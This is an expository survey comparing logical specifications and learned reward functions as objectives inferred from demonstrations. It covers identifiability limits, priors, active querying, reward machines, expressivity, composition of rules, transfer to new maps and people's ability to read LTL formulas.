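Better-chosen maps make it easier to infer the objective from demonstrations. If the quickest route crosses water and then a drying tile, but every demonstrator takes a longer route that stays dry, a learner that models planning will favour the rule "never get wet". The automaton search learned the drying rule from a detour in a similar way.

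### Learning from acceptable examples alone

The computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied an abstract version of the problem in 1967. A learner receives strings from an unknown language, which is a set of strings. It eventually sees every string in the language and none from outside it. The learner guesses the language after each string. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right language, even if it never knows that they have.

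Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. The proof imagines a teacher who sets a trap:

1. The teacher picks an infinite language in the class and repeats one of its strings until the learner guesses the language that contains only that string. The learner must do this eventually, because that finite language might be the right answer.
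2. The teacher then adds a second string and repeats both until the learner guesses the language that contains exactly those two.
3. The teacher continues in the same way through the whole infinite language. Every string in it appears, but the learner never stops changing its mind.

Finite automata can describe every finite set of strings and many infinite ones. The theorem therefore applies to a learner that searches all finite automata over traces of any length and receives only a stream of acceptable examples.

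If traces have a fixed length, there are finitely many specifications, so a learner can always succeed in Gold's sense. It guesses a candidate specification that fits the examples and contains no smaller candidate that also fits. Eventually the examples rule out every candidate that lacks an acceptable trace, and the correct one is the smallest left. But if the candidates are all 2⁶⁴ sets of the robot's traces, this learner always guesses exactly the traces it has seen, so it never generalises and is correct only once it has seen every acceptable trace.

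Gold's guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it doesn't tell us how good the guess is after five examples. However, his model leaves out evidence that demonstrations can supply, such as how often the demonstrator does something and which shorter routes it passes up.

### The work that priors do

The score from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rewards memorising in the same way. Suppose the 64 traces are equally likely under random actions. Random actions then produce one of the five demonstrations with probability 5/64, so the set containing only those five has a weight of (64/5)⁵, or about 344,000. A rule that accepts those five and three others has a weight of about 33,000. No set scores higher than the memorised one, and an agent that adopted it would count every other trace as a failure.

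That didn't happen in the gridworld experiment because the grammar couldn't express a list of traces. Its 930 candidates were all short statements about tile colours, and about ten yes-or-no answers could identify one. Picking one of the 2⁶⁴ sets would take 64, so the researchers supplied most of the missing information when they wrote the grammar.

Other methods supply it through a prior, which is the learner's preference among candidates before seeing any data. The table shows how different priors treat the water example, assuming that an agent acting at random would sometimes get wet but no demonstrator ever does.

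| Prior over | What it favours | Effect in the water example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula length | Short formulas | Prefers "never get wet" to the much longer drying rule |
| Templates | Conjunctions of a few standard clauses | Adds "never get wet" at odds of about 128 to 1 |
| Automaton size | Few internal states and transitions | Prefers "never get wet", which needs three states for the whole task instead of five |
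| Reward features and weights | Weighted sums of chosen features, often with small weights | Puts a negative weight on being wet |

Shah and colleagues give each possible "always" clause prior odds of 4 to 1. The odds in the second row are these prior odds multiplied by 32, the factor from five demonstrations that satisfy the clause.

If the designers intended the drying rule, every method in the table favors the wrong rule. The original score does too, because "never get wet" is the stricter rule. The reward learner makes a milder version of this mistake, since a robot with a moderate negative weight on being wet will still cross water if recharging is worth enough. That is an advantage if the designers meant the drying rule, but a fault if they meant "never".

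A specification's simplicity also depends on the vocabulary. "Never get wet" is short because the designers made water an atomic proposition. If they had also provided "wet while on a charger" as a proposition, the drying rule would be just as short. Choosing propositions is much like choosing reward features, and either choice can determine the result before the learner sees a demonstration.

In the automaton experiments, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed plain tiles from the labelled examples and merged each run of the same colour into a single tile. These easily overlooked assumptions favour automata that don't count. They suit the recharge task, but a learner set up this way couldn't learn "no more than two water tiles in a row".

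Priors are easier to state for specifications than for reward functions. Designers can often say in advance that a rule should be short or have the form "always avoid something", but few people have useful expectations about whether a reward weight should be −3 or −7. Reward designers can still state some expectations, such as that touching lava should never earn a positive reward.

### When the demonstrator may be irrational

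The learners so far assume a rough model of how a demonstrator turns a goal into actions. The maximum-entropy models, for instance, treat mistakes as random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner" that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders, and the learner has access only to the resulting policy.

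Any reward function is then compatible with any policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. Some other explanations are just as unhelpful. The person might receive a reward of 1 for whatever they do and always take the largest immediate reward, or receive −1 for whatever they do and always take the smallest.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not exclude these explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.

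1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so a full explanation can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The degenerate explanations above take only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible.
3. A realistic explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore probably more complex.

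The third step is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Another result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Watching the person in more environments won't necessarily help, since a planner that works against its reward can do so in every environment.

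The same problem arises when the objective is a logical specification instead of a numerical reward. A planner can ignore a specification as easily as a reward, and someone who irrationally tries to break a rule behaves just like someone who rationally tries to satisfy its negation. The tie between a rule and its negation in the specification score is an example of this problem. The premise that broke the tie was that the demonstrator does at least as well as random. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, because it concerns what counts as rational and no amount of behaviour can establish it.

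The assumption that demonstrators satisfy the intended specification more often than chance is mild as such assumptions go, but it can fail. Suppose random movement touches lava half the time, and a demonstrator who has misread the map drives into it in four of five runs. The learner gives "never touch lava" zero weight because the demonstrator satisfied it less often than chance. It gives "touch lava at least once" a weight of 2.6, which makes that a better explanation than "anything goes".

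Less extreme errors in a learner's assumptions about the demonstrator also matter. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that turns out to be closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. A specification learner would make the same mistake, since the trace satisfies "go for a walk" and violates "get a drink".

In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. They ran IRL on her choices with a model that treats her as rational apart from random errors. After six days of waiting, it inferred with high confidence that she didn't care about the task. A model that allowed for procrastination never reached high confidence in this. A specification might do better here, because finishing on the last day satisfies "finish by the deadline" as fully as finishing on the first.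 But it would also ignore the timing, which would be a loss if Alice cared about finishing early.

### Asking about the trace in dispute

A learner that can ask questions can choose between candidate rules without waiting for a demonstration that separates them. To choose between "never get wet" and "dry before recharging", it can show the teacher a trace that goes from water to a drying tile to a charger and ask whether the trace is acceptable, and a single honest answer eliminates one of the rules.

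Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, turn this idea into an algorithm for LTL on finite traces:

1. The teacher labels a starting sample of traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels, and takes one of the shortest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula and searches for a trace on which the two disagree. If none exists, they are equivalent, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
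4. Otherwise the teacher labels that trace. The learner discards every formula that gives the wrong answer, and if the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
5. The process repeats until no remaining formula disagrees with the hypothesis on any trace.

The algorithm always ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one if the intended formula is on the list, the labels are correct, and the search for disagreements is complete. In the worst case, it needs one question fewer than the number of non-equivalent candidates.

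In practice, it needed far fewer. Roy and Huang tested it five times on each of 36 target formulas, 20 with arbitrary traces and 16 in four standard simulated environments. A program that knew the target acted as the teacher. The learner succeeded in all 180 runs. After a starting sample of ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 questions for arbitrary traces and 2.5 in the environments, even though the list sometimes contained millions of formulas.

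The environments needed fewer questions partly because fewer differences between formulas matter there. In the taxi environment, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them" are equivalent because delivery requires a pickup, so the learner treats either as correct. The difference would matter if someone later used the formula in a setting where delivery was possible without a pickup.

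Stopping early made the learner less reliable. When it compared its hypothesis with only three rival formulas per round, it found the target in 64 to 100 of 100 runs with arbitrary traces, depending on which rivals it tried first, and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments. Running 300 random tests on each of the 135 wrong formulas from the environments caught only 21 of them. The others differed from the target on at most an estimated 0.2 per cent of random traces. A formula with a low error rate on ordinary behaviour may therefore still be wrong about a rare situation, and a planner that optimises the formula may steer towards that situation.

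Reward learners can ask questions too, such as by asking people to compare two traces. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work by Amin and Singh, who showed that watching optimal behaviour across all possible environment dynamics can resolve the ambiguity left by seeing only one. The specification learner's advantage is that it chooses from a finite list, so its questions can eventually eliminate every other candidate. Reward weights vary continuously, so a finite number of comparisons usually narrows their range without fixing exact values, although a narrow range may be enough for the agent.

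The guarantee holds only if the list includes the intended rule. In the experiments, the size limit was always one more than the target's size, which a real user wouldn't know. If the rule is missing, the labels may eventually eliminate every candidate, which at least shows that something is wrong. But a wrong formula may agree with every label. This happened when Roy and Huang gave the learner false hints that restricted its search. Even with exhaustive comparison, its success rate fell to between 54 and 74 per cent, depending on the kind of hint and the setting. The teacher's labels were all correct, and the returned formulas agreed with all of them.

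## Objectives that depend on history

Roy and Huang's learner could not learn the intended rule when it was missing from its list, even with correct labels. Reward learners that consider only Markovian rewards have a similar problem, because such rewards cannot express some intentions. How much this favours specifications depends on whether expressing those intentions requires logic or only memory.

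### A rule that no fixed policy can follow

Arnold and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as three rooms in a row. From either end room, the robot can only go to the middle. From the middle it can go left or right. It must obey two norms:

- After the left room, it must go to the middle and then to the right room.
- After the right room, it must go to the middle and then not back to the right room.

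Together, these norms require the robot to walk back and forth between the two ends, so the correct action in the middle room alternates. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, can't alternate in this way.

Most such policies fail more than half the time, although Arnold and colleagues say that every one fails half the time. Their figure is right for a fixed choice judged on the visits that a correct robot makes to the middle room, but a robot that follows its own fixed choice usually does worse. Suppose it goes right from the middle with probability x. After the first trip, it also arrives from the right with probability x, because its previous choice took it there. It obeys the norms only when it continues in the same direction, which has probability 2x(1 − x). This is one half if the robot flips a fair coin and zero if it always turns the same way.

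No Markovian reward on these three states captures the norms. Arnold and colleagues rely on a textbook theorem that some stationary policy always maximises such a reward, but this can also be shown directly. Let A be the discounted reward for a trip from the middle to the left room and back, and B the reward for the same trip to the right. A robot that alternates earns A and B in turn, so one that always makes the better trip earns at least as much. If A and B are equal, every policy earns the same. An IRL system therefore cannot find a reward that makes obeying the norms better than breaking them, however long it watches a perfect demonstrator.

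### One bit of memory

The robot only needs to remember which end room it visited last. A reward machine with two internal states can store this:

| Machine state | Robot enters the left room | Robot enters the right room |
|---|---|---|
| Last end was left (start) | Reward 0, no change | Reward 1, switch to "last end was right" |
| Last end was right | Reward 1, switch to "last end was left" | Reward 0, no change |

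The robot earns nothing for entering the middle room, and doing so doesn't change the machine's state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that starts in the left room and walks back and forth earns about 4.7. One that flips a coin in the middle earns about 2.4 on average, one that always turns right earns 0.9, and one that always turns left earns nothing.

The robot's policy must also take the machine's state as an input. In the example, this splits the middle room into two states, "middle, coming from the left" and "middle, coming from the right". *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) proves for a similar kind of machine that the policy needs no other memory.

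Arnold and colleagues anticipated this repair, which they call "moral splitting". They object that IRL doesn't identify which states to split, so something else has to. If the designers don't know which facts about the past matter, they could record everything, but then the robot would never enter the same state twice. After 20 choices in the middle room, there are more than a million possible histories, and a learner that treats each one separately can't apply what it learned from one to another. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this growth as one reason to study Markovian rewards instead of rewards that depend on the whole history.

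Recording a list of facts that might matter requires fewer states, but the number still grows quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts about the past can split each state into as many as 1,024 versions, and 30 can split it into about a billion.

Specification learners also have to learn what to remember. The automaton search described earlier does this by trying automata with different internal states, and Shehab and colleagues' method does something similar for reward machines. The objection is therefore a good one against standard IRL, but it doesn't show that the learned objective has to be logical. Even Arnold and colleagues' proposed hybrid, in which logical norms constrain a reward-maximising agent, could learn its norms by inferring automata.

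### Turning a formula into a reward

Agents that learn to satisfy formulas usually do so by maximising a reward. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains that most methods turn the LTL formula into an automaton, combine it with the environment, and construct a reward for the combination. For formulas on finite traces, Adalat and Belardinelli describe a simple reward that is 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

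Depending on when the reward is given, a robot that violates the specification can collect more reward than one that satisfies it. Suppose designers apply this recipe to the five-state automaton for the recharge task, with traces of 20 steps and no discounting. A robot that recharges at step 5 and drives into lava at step 15 collects a total reward of 10, although its trace violates the specification. A robot that recharges safely at step 20 satisfies the specification but collects only 1.

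Designers can avoid this by giving the reward once, at the end of the trace, if the automaton is then in an accepting state. The expected reward is then the probability of satisfying the specification, multiplied by a constant discount that doesn't affect how policies rank. A reward machine that detects when the trace ends can therefore rank policies exactly as any specification over fixed-length traces does.

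### Endless traces

The comparison changes when traces never end. Subramani and colleagues checked, for every pair of their 17 formalisms, whether each could express the other. They count one formalism as able to express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They rank only stationary policies, but their findings that one formalism cannot express another also hold for policies with memory.

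The table shows three rankings from their proofs. Both kinds of reward in it are discounted.

| Desired ranking | Markovian reward | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing different jobs in two rooms beats doing the same job in both | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never leaving a room beats any chance of leaving, and all such chances are equally bad | No | No | Yes |
| A beats B, and B beats C, with no randomness | Yes | Yes | No |

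The proof for the ranking about jobs uses a robot that alternates between a kitchen and a hall, starting in either with equal probability. On every visit it either vacuums or mops. The designers want it to vacuum one room and mop the other, and don't mind which is which. A Markovian reward gives a separate number to each job in each room. Together, the two acceptable policies use each of the four numbers once, and so do the two unacceptable policies. The two pairs therefore have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones. A reward machine that records the previous job can give a reward whenever the next job is different. Subramani and colleagues adapted this proof from Abel and colleagues.

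The ranking about leaving is the one case in the table where LTL does better than a reward machine. Suppose a robot leaves a room with probability α at each step and can never return. Its chance of satisfying "never leave" on an endless trace is 1 if α is zero and 0 otherwise, as with Littman and colleagues' formula "always good". Suppose it instead earns 1 for each step it starts in the room, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its expected total is 10 if it never leaves, about 9.9 if α is 0.001, and 1 if it leaves immediately. A reward machine's memory can't turn this gradual decline into a jump, because a tiny α hardly affects the early steps and discounting makes the later ones almost worthless.

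However, Subramani and colleagues show that a Markovian reward also produces the jump if the agent maximises the average reward per step over an endless trace instead of a discounted sum. The average is 1 for a robot that never leaves and 0 for any robot that eventually leaves. The jump disappears on fixed-length traces.

It's also unclear whether people would want this ranking, which treats a robot that leaves once in a million steps on average as no better than one that leaves immediately.

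Rewards have the advantage in the last row of the table. Suppose a waiting robot can stand forever against the wall, in the middle of the corridor, or in a doorway, blocking it. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 per step rank these three policies, while a formula must leave two of them tied, however much memory its automaton has. This matters whenever people care how good or bad a behaviour is.

### What it takes to express a task

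These failures depend on requiring the objective to rank all policies correctly, including suboptimal ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if a task is a single deterministic stationary policy, there is always a Markovian reward that makes that policy optimal. They still require the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. A reward that identifies the best policy but misranks the others could lead training to settle on a bad one.

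Abel and colleagues consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of traces. For each definition, they find tasks that no Markovian reward can express. In one of their examples, whether such a reward exists depends on whether the acceptable policies must tie for best. To adapt it to the cleaning robot, suppose the only unacceptable policy is to mop both rooms. If the three acceptable policies must tie, mopping and vacuuming must earn the same reward in the kitchen, and likewise in the hall, so mopping both rooms ties with them too. If the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable one, a small penalty for mopping in each room is enough.

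They also provide algorithms that take an environment and a task, and either construct a suitable Markovian reward or establish that none exists. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Designers could use these algorithms to find out whether a task needs memory in a particular environment. But they would have to state the task first, whereas a system that learns from demonstrations has to infer it.

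A reward function with memory can express some intentions that seem to favor logical specifications. Skalse and Abate describe someone who prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. The specification "collect at least 5" ranks the guaranteed option higher because it succeeds with probability 1, while the gamble succeeds with probability one half. A reward machine that tracks the total up to 5 and gives a reward on reaching it would produce the same ranking.

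Other intentions are hard to express as either a logical specification or a reward function. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction to always be able to return to the start, and prove that Markovian rewards typically can't express tasks of this kind. The instruction is also difficult for a logical specification, which applies to what the agent did rather than what it could have done. Designers could supply "return is possible" as an atomic proposition, but they could also give that fact to a reward function as a feature of the state.

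### Memory or logic

Subramani and colleagues also consider functions that can assign any number to a whole trace. These functions can express every ranking that LTL, reward machines and both kinds of Markovian reward can, but they are generally intractable to optimise.

Reward models for language models are a practical example of scoring whole traces. Developers commonly train a reward model on people's preferences between complete responses, and it then gives one score to a prompt and response together. That score can depend on whether the end of an answer contradicts its beginning, so it isn't Markovian in the sense that critics of reward learning mean. Earlier reward models were often more limited. Subramani and colleagues cite 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who used a reward model that scored single transitions to teach a simulated agent to do backflips.

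A reward model that reads the full text takes the entire history as input. Arnold and colleagues thought this would make generalisation impracticable, but their argument applies to a learner that treats every history as a separate state. A neural network can group histories it has never seen by giving them similar scores, without anyone specifying the groups. It may still group them wrongly, and a model that scores one response at a time can't enforce a rule that spans several conversations.

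On this evidence, nearly all of the expressive advantage comes from memory. A Markovian reward on the original states cannot express the three rooms, the cleaning jobs or the recharge robot's water rule, but a small reward machine can express each of them. LTL's only advantage over reward machines in these comparisons depends on infinite traces, and undiscounted rewards share it.

Logic may still help a learner decide what to remember. The grammar in the gridworld experiment, for example, limited the learner to the kinds of memory needed for 930 short formulas about tile colours. But a reward learner could get the same help by using the grammar to generate reward machines.

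## Combining learned objectives and moving them to new environments

Designers often want to reuse what a system has learned, such as by giving a new rule to a robot that already knows its job or moving the robot to another building. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that designers can do this safely with specifications, whereas combining rewards is usually an "ad-hoc procedure".

### And, or and if

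A specification gives each trace a 1 or a 0, so two specifications A and B combine by simple arithmetic:

| Combination | Value for a trace ξ | Acceptable traces |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (conjunction) | min(A(ξ), B(ξ)) | Those that satisfy both |
| A or B (disjunction) | max(A(ξ), B(ξ)) | Those that satisfy at least one |
| If A then B (implication) | max(1 − A(ξ), B(ξ)) | Those that violate A or satisfy B |

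The usual way to combine rewards is to add them, perhaps with weights, but a sum behaves differently from a logical "and". Suppose a robot that often slips can either stay where it is or try to reach a charger. If it tries, it recharges safely 40 per cent of the time and falls into lava first the other 60 per cent.

| Policy | Chance of avoiding lava | Chance of recharging | Sum of the two | Chance of doing both |
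|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Try | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximises the sum stays put and never does the job, while one that maximises the conjunction attempts the job and usually falls into lava. Conjunction expresses "do both" better than addition does, but it isn't always more cautious, because a flat battery counts as just as much of a failure as falling into lava.

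### The lava failure

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward. When they removed one charging tile from the map, that reward led the agent into lava. A safe route to another charger remained, but a route through the lava had a higher total reward at the discount factor of 0.69.

A simpler example shows how this can happen. Recharging earns a reward of 1 and ends the trace, and touching lava subtracts 0.5. The short path enters lava at step 1 and reaches the charger at step 2, so its total is −0.5 + 0.69 = 0.19. The only other path is a safe detour.

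| Length of detour | Total for the detour | Total through lava | Agent's choice | Break-even lava penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.69³ ≈ 0.33 | 0.19 | Detour | 0.69 − 0.33 ≈ 0.36 |
| 8 steps | 0.69⁷ ≈ 0.07 | 0.19 | Lava | 0.69 − 0.07 ≈ 0.62 |

The penalty of 0.5 is high enough on the first map but too low on the second. An observer can't discover the problem by watching an optimal agent on the first map, because every penalty above 0.36 produces the same behaviour there.

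The obvious reply is to use a bigger penalty. In this example, 0.69 is enough for a detour of any length, because the path through lava then earns nothing. But the penalty that is large enough generally depends on the environment. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks without discounting and derive a penalty that makes every optimal policy as safe as possible. It has to exceed

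(highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C

where D is the longest expected time to finish the task, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. C is 1 if the environment has no randomness. With ordinary rewards between −0.1 and 1, a map where D is 20 needs a penalty of 22, and one where D is 200 needs 220. An agent can estimate the penalty as it learns, but in a random environment it does so partly by raising the penalty after each accident.

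Discounting creates a further problem when harm comes late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that, once it enters an unsafe state, stays there and pays a penalty at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.69, the paper's bound requires a penalty above 0.45 per step if harm follows a mistake within one step, and above about 40 if harm can take ten steps.

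### What conjunction guarantees

Any trace that satisfies a conjunction satisfies each of its parts, on any map. For example, a trace that touches lava cannot satisfy "recharge and never touch lava", even if avoiding the lava requires a long detour. Likewise, a policy that satisfies the conjunction 95 per cent of the time satisfies each part at least 95 per cent of the time.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they say that their robot's combined rules would still work without the charging tile. They do not report testing the robot on the changed map. Their robot was also given the lava rule and learned only the drying rule, whereas the reward learner had to infer from demonstrations how bad lava was. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the form of the objective than about learning it.

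A reward function can avoid this failure too. Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 for recharging, but only if the robot has never touched lava. The eight-step detour then receives 0.07 and the path through lava receives nothing. The failure came from weighing lava against charging, which a reward function doesn't have to do. If the robot can slip, discounting may still favour a quick, risky route over a slow, safe one, unless the reward comes at the end of a trace of fixed length.

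### When the parts are wrong

An agent that satisfies a conjunction of learned rules satisfies every one of them, but the learned rules may differ from the intended ones. Suppose a system learns 20 rules, and each misclassifies 1 per cent of traces, independently of the others. About 18 per cent of traces (1 − 0.99²⁰) are then misclassified by at least one rule. Without independence, the figure can range from 1 per cent, if all the rules misclassify the same traces, to 20 per cent, if no two rules misclassify the same trace.

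Most of these mistakes make the combined specification too strict. A trace that obeys all 20 intended rules has an 18 per cent chance of being rejected, because one mistaken rule is enough to reject it. A trace that breaks exactly one intended rule is accepted only if the learned version of that rule wrongly accepts it and the other 19 correctly accept it, which happens about 0.8 per cent of the time. Joining the rules with "or" reverses this, because one mistaken rule is then enough to accept a trace.

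A learner may also fail to find the parts of an objective separately, as happened with the lava and drying rules in Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's test with a slipping robot. The earlier gridworld experiment avoided this difficulty because the robot only had to add one rule to those it already knew, rather than learn several rules separately and then combine them.

### When the parts conflict

Rules that are individually reasonable may be impossible to satisfy together. Sometimes the conflict is purely logical, as with "reach a yellow tile" and "never touch a yellow tile". A SAT solver can detect this by checking whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used one to determine which candidate rules implied which others. The same kind of check finds contradictions, since two rules contradict each other exactly when one implies the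 negation of the other.

Other conflicts depend on the environment. "Recharge" and "never get wet" are compatible until someone puts the robot on a map where water surrounds the charger. A solver can find this conflict only if it also has a model of the map.

When conflicting rules make a specification impossible to satisfy, every policy scores 0, so a policy that drives into lava scores as well as any other. Someone therefore has to check for conflicts before the agent acts and decide which rule should take priority.

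Adding learned rewards together hides such conflicts, because the sum still ranks the options. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant that books a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, so one learned reward gives an hour nine times the weight of a dollar. Her past choices favour cheap flights, so another gives a dollar nine times the weight of an hour. The sum ranks the five-hour flight first, although neither reward does, and doesn't show that the two rewards conflict.

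Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant stay uncertain among a range of rewards and ask Alice before booking. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) also avoids simply adding rewards together. It treats rewards that designers wrote separately for different environments as evidence about a single underlying reward. Reward learners can therefore detect a conflict if they compare the rewards before merging them, but the comparison doesn't give a yes-or-no answer about whether the goals are compatible, as a solver would.

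### Rewards that combine like logic

Some rewards do obey the rules of logic. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for tasks that meet three conditions:

- The tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics, with no randomness.
- Their rewards differ only in the states where a task can end.
- Each ending pays one of two values, high or low.

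Taking the smaller of two such rewards gives "and", taking the larger gives "or", and swapping high and low gives "not". Averaging does not give "and", because an ending that satisfies only one task still gets a middling reward.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues combine learned behaviour as well as objectives. An ordinary value function estimates how much reward the agent can get by pursuing its best option, so it may contain nothing about a more distant goal that two tasks share. In their method, the agent instead learns the value of heading for each possible end state. In a grid with four rooms, an agent that had learned "go to a top room" and "go to a left room" could perform all 16 logical combinations of those tasks without further training. In a video game, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect only blue squares. When two logical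 specifications are combined, by contrast, the agent still has to find a policy that satisfies the result.

But these rewards are close to being specifications. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that each task in the algebra corresponds to a set of desired endings, and that joining two tasks with "and" gives the overlap of their sets. This suggests that clean composition comes from a yes-or-no structure, which rewards can have but often don't.

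The combined reward can also fail in the same way as the lava penalty. In Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's room experiments, a desired ending gives a reward of 2, an undesired one gives −0.1, and each step gives −0.1. If the desired ending is more than 21 steps further away than an undesired one, an agent that maximises this reward will go to the undesired one. A larger gap between the two ending rewards fixes this on any given map, but a larger map may need a larger gap.

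Randomness weakens the result further. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct environments in which every possible set of desired endings requires a different action. With 16 endings there are 65,535 such sets, so no small collection of learned behaviours covers them all. In their experiments with an agent that slipped at random, the combined policies stayed close to optimal when slips were rare and did worse as slips became more common.

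Rewards learned from people's preferences rarely meet the three conditions, but designers can still make a sum behave more like "and". In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) convert the scores from separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models into probabilities that a response beats a reference answer. They then add the logarithms of these probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities.

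If one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has a 45 per cent chance on one and 99 per cent on the other, their raw scores have the same total. After the conversion, the balanced response has a joint probability of 0.81 and the other has 0.45. However helpful a response is, its joint probability cannot exceed its probability of being harmless. The method assumes that judgements of the two properties are independent for any given response. In experiments evaluated by a separate model, models trained this way improved substantially more on both properties than models trained on the raw sum.

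### What carries over to a new map

A rule carries over to a new environment only if its atomic propositions keep their meaning. "Never touch red" worked as a lava rule because red tiles were lava on both maps. In a building with red carpets and black lava, the same formula would forbid the carpets and permit the lava. A reward function that penalizes red would fail in the same way.

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) shows how much a learned formula depends on its propositions. A simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding obstacles. From one demonstration, the learner missed the rule that coffee comes before the goal, because the best route on that map was the same with or without it. The learner found the rule after a demonstration on a second floor plan, where the demonstrator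 doubled back for the coffee. The researchers then used the formula to plan a route on a third map.

The formula preserved the order of the visits, but the researchers supplied the locations of the mug, coffee machine, goal and obstacles on the maps used for learning. With the same information, a reward machine that gave a reward after a correct sequence of visits could transfer just as well. The lava failure is different, because the reward failed even though "red" kept its meaning. Good propositions don't prevent this kind of failure when an objective's trade-offs change with distance.

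More varied training can also help learned rewards transfer, without any logical specifications. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot arm a known reward for each task and had it learn a shared reward for moving at a particular speed. When the learner saw a single task with a single target, it imitated the expert's speed, but a new agent trained on the finished reward did not, even on the same task. In another test, new agents trained on rewards learned from one kind of task reached 82 to 93 per cent of the target speed on that kind of task, but only 20 to 50 per cent on others. Learning from several kinds of task at once produced a reward that transferred to new ones.

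## Whether people can read a learned specification

Many errors in a learned objective would do no harm if someone noticed them before the agent acted. Advocates of specifications expect people to notice them because a formula consists of named facts and a few connectives, whereas a neural network consists of numbers with no individual meaning. But reading a formula involves several abilities, and people may have some without the others:

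- **Parsing** is working out what the formula states.
- **Predicting** is telling whether the formula allows a given trace.
- **Spotting a mismatch** is noticing that the formula allows something unwanted or forbids something wanted.

Only spotting a mismatch catches a learning error, since someone can parse a wrong formula perfectly.

### Reading the drying rule

The rule that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' learner inferred for the recharge robot was

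H( if (yellow and P(blue)) then ((not blue) S brown) )

Someone who parses it correctly might say, "Whenever the robot is on a charger after touching water, it has been on a drying tile and hasn't touched water since." Now suppose the learner had instead returned

H( if (yellow and P(blue)) then P(brown) )

In words, whenever the robot is on a charger after touching water, it has been on a drying tile at some point. This ignores the order of events, though it sounds like the same rule.

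| Trace | Drying rule | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| water, drying tile, charger | Allowed | Allowed |
| drying tile, water, charger | Forbidden | Allowed |
| charger, water, plain tile | Allowed | Allowed |

The last trace tests whether a reader can predict what the drying rule forbids. The rule only applies while the robot is on a charger, so it doesn't forbid this trace, though a reader might expect it to because the robot ends up wet. Of the three, only the middle trace exposes the faulty rule. A reader who could judge all three correctly would still miss the fault if they never thought of that trace.

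### How well people parse formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. They started the project after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They developed their questions in a first round with 90 students in a logic course, then tested three more groups.

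| Group | Errors translating LTL into English | Errors translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew some LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

These results are fairly encouraging for learned specifications, because checking a learned formula requires reading it but not writing it. However, the formulas were short, and most of the readers had recently studied the subject.

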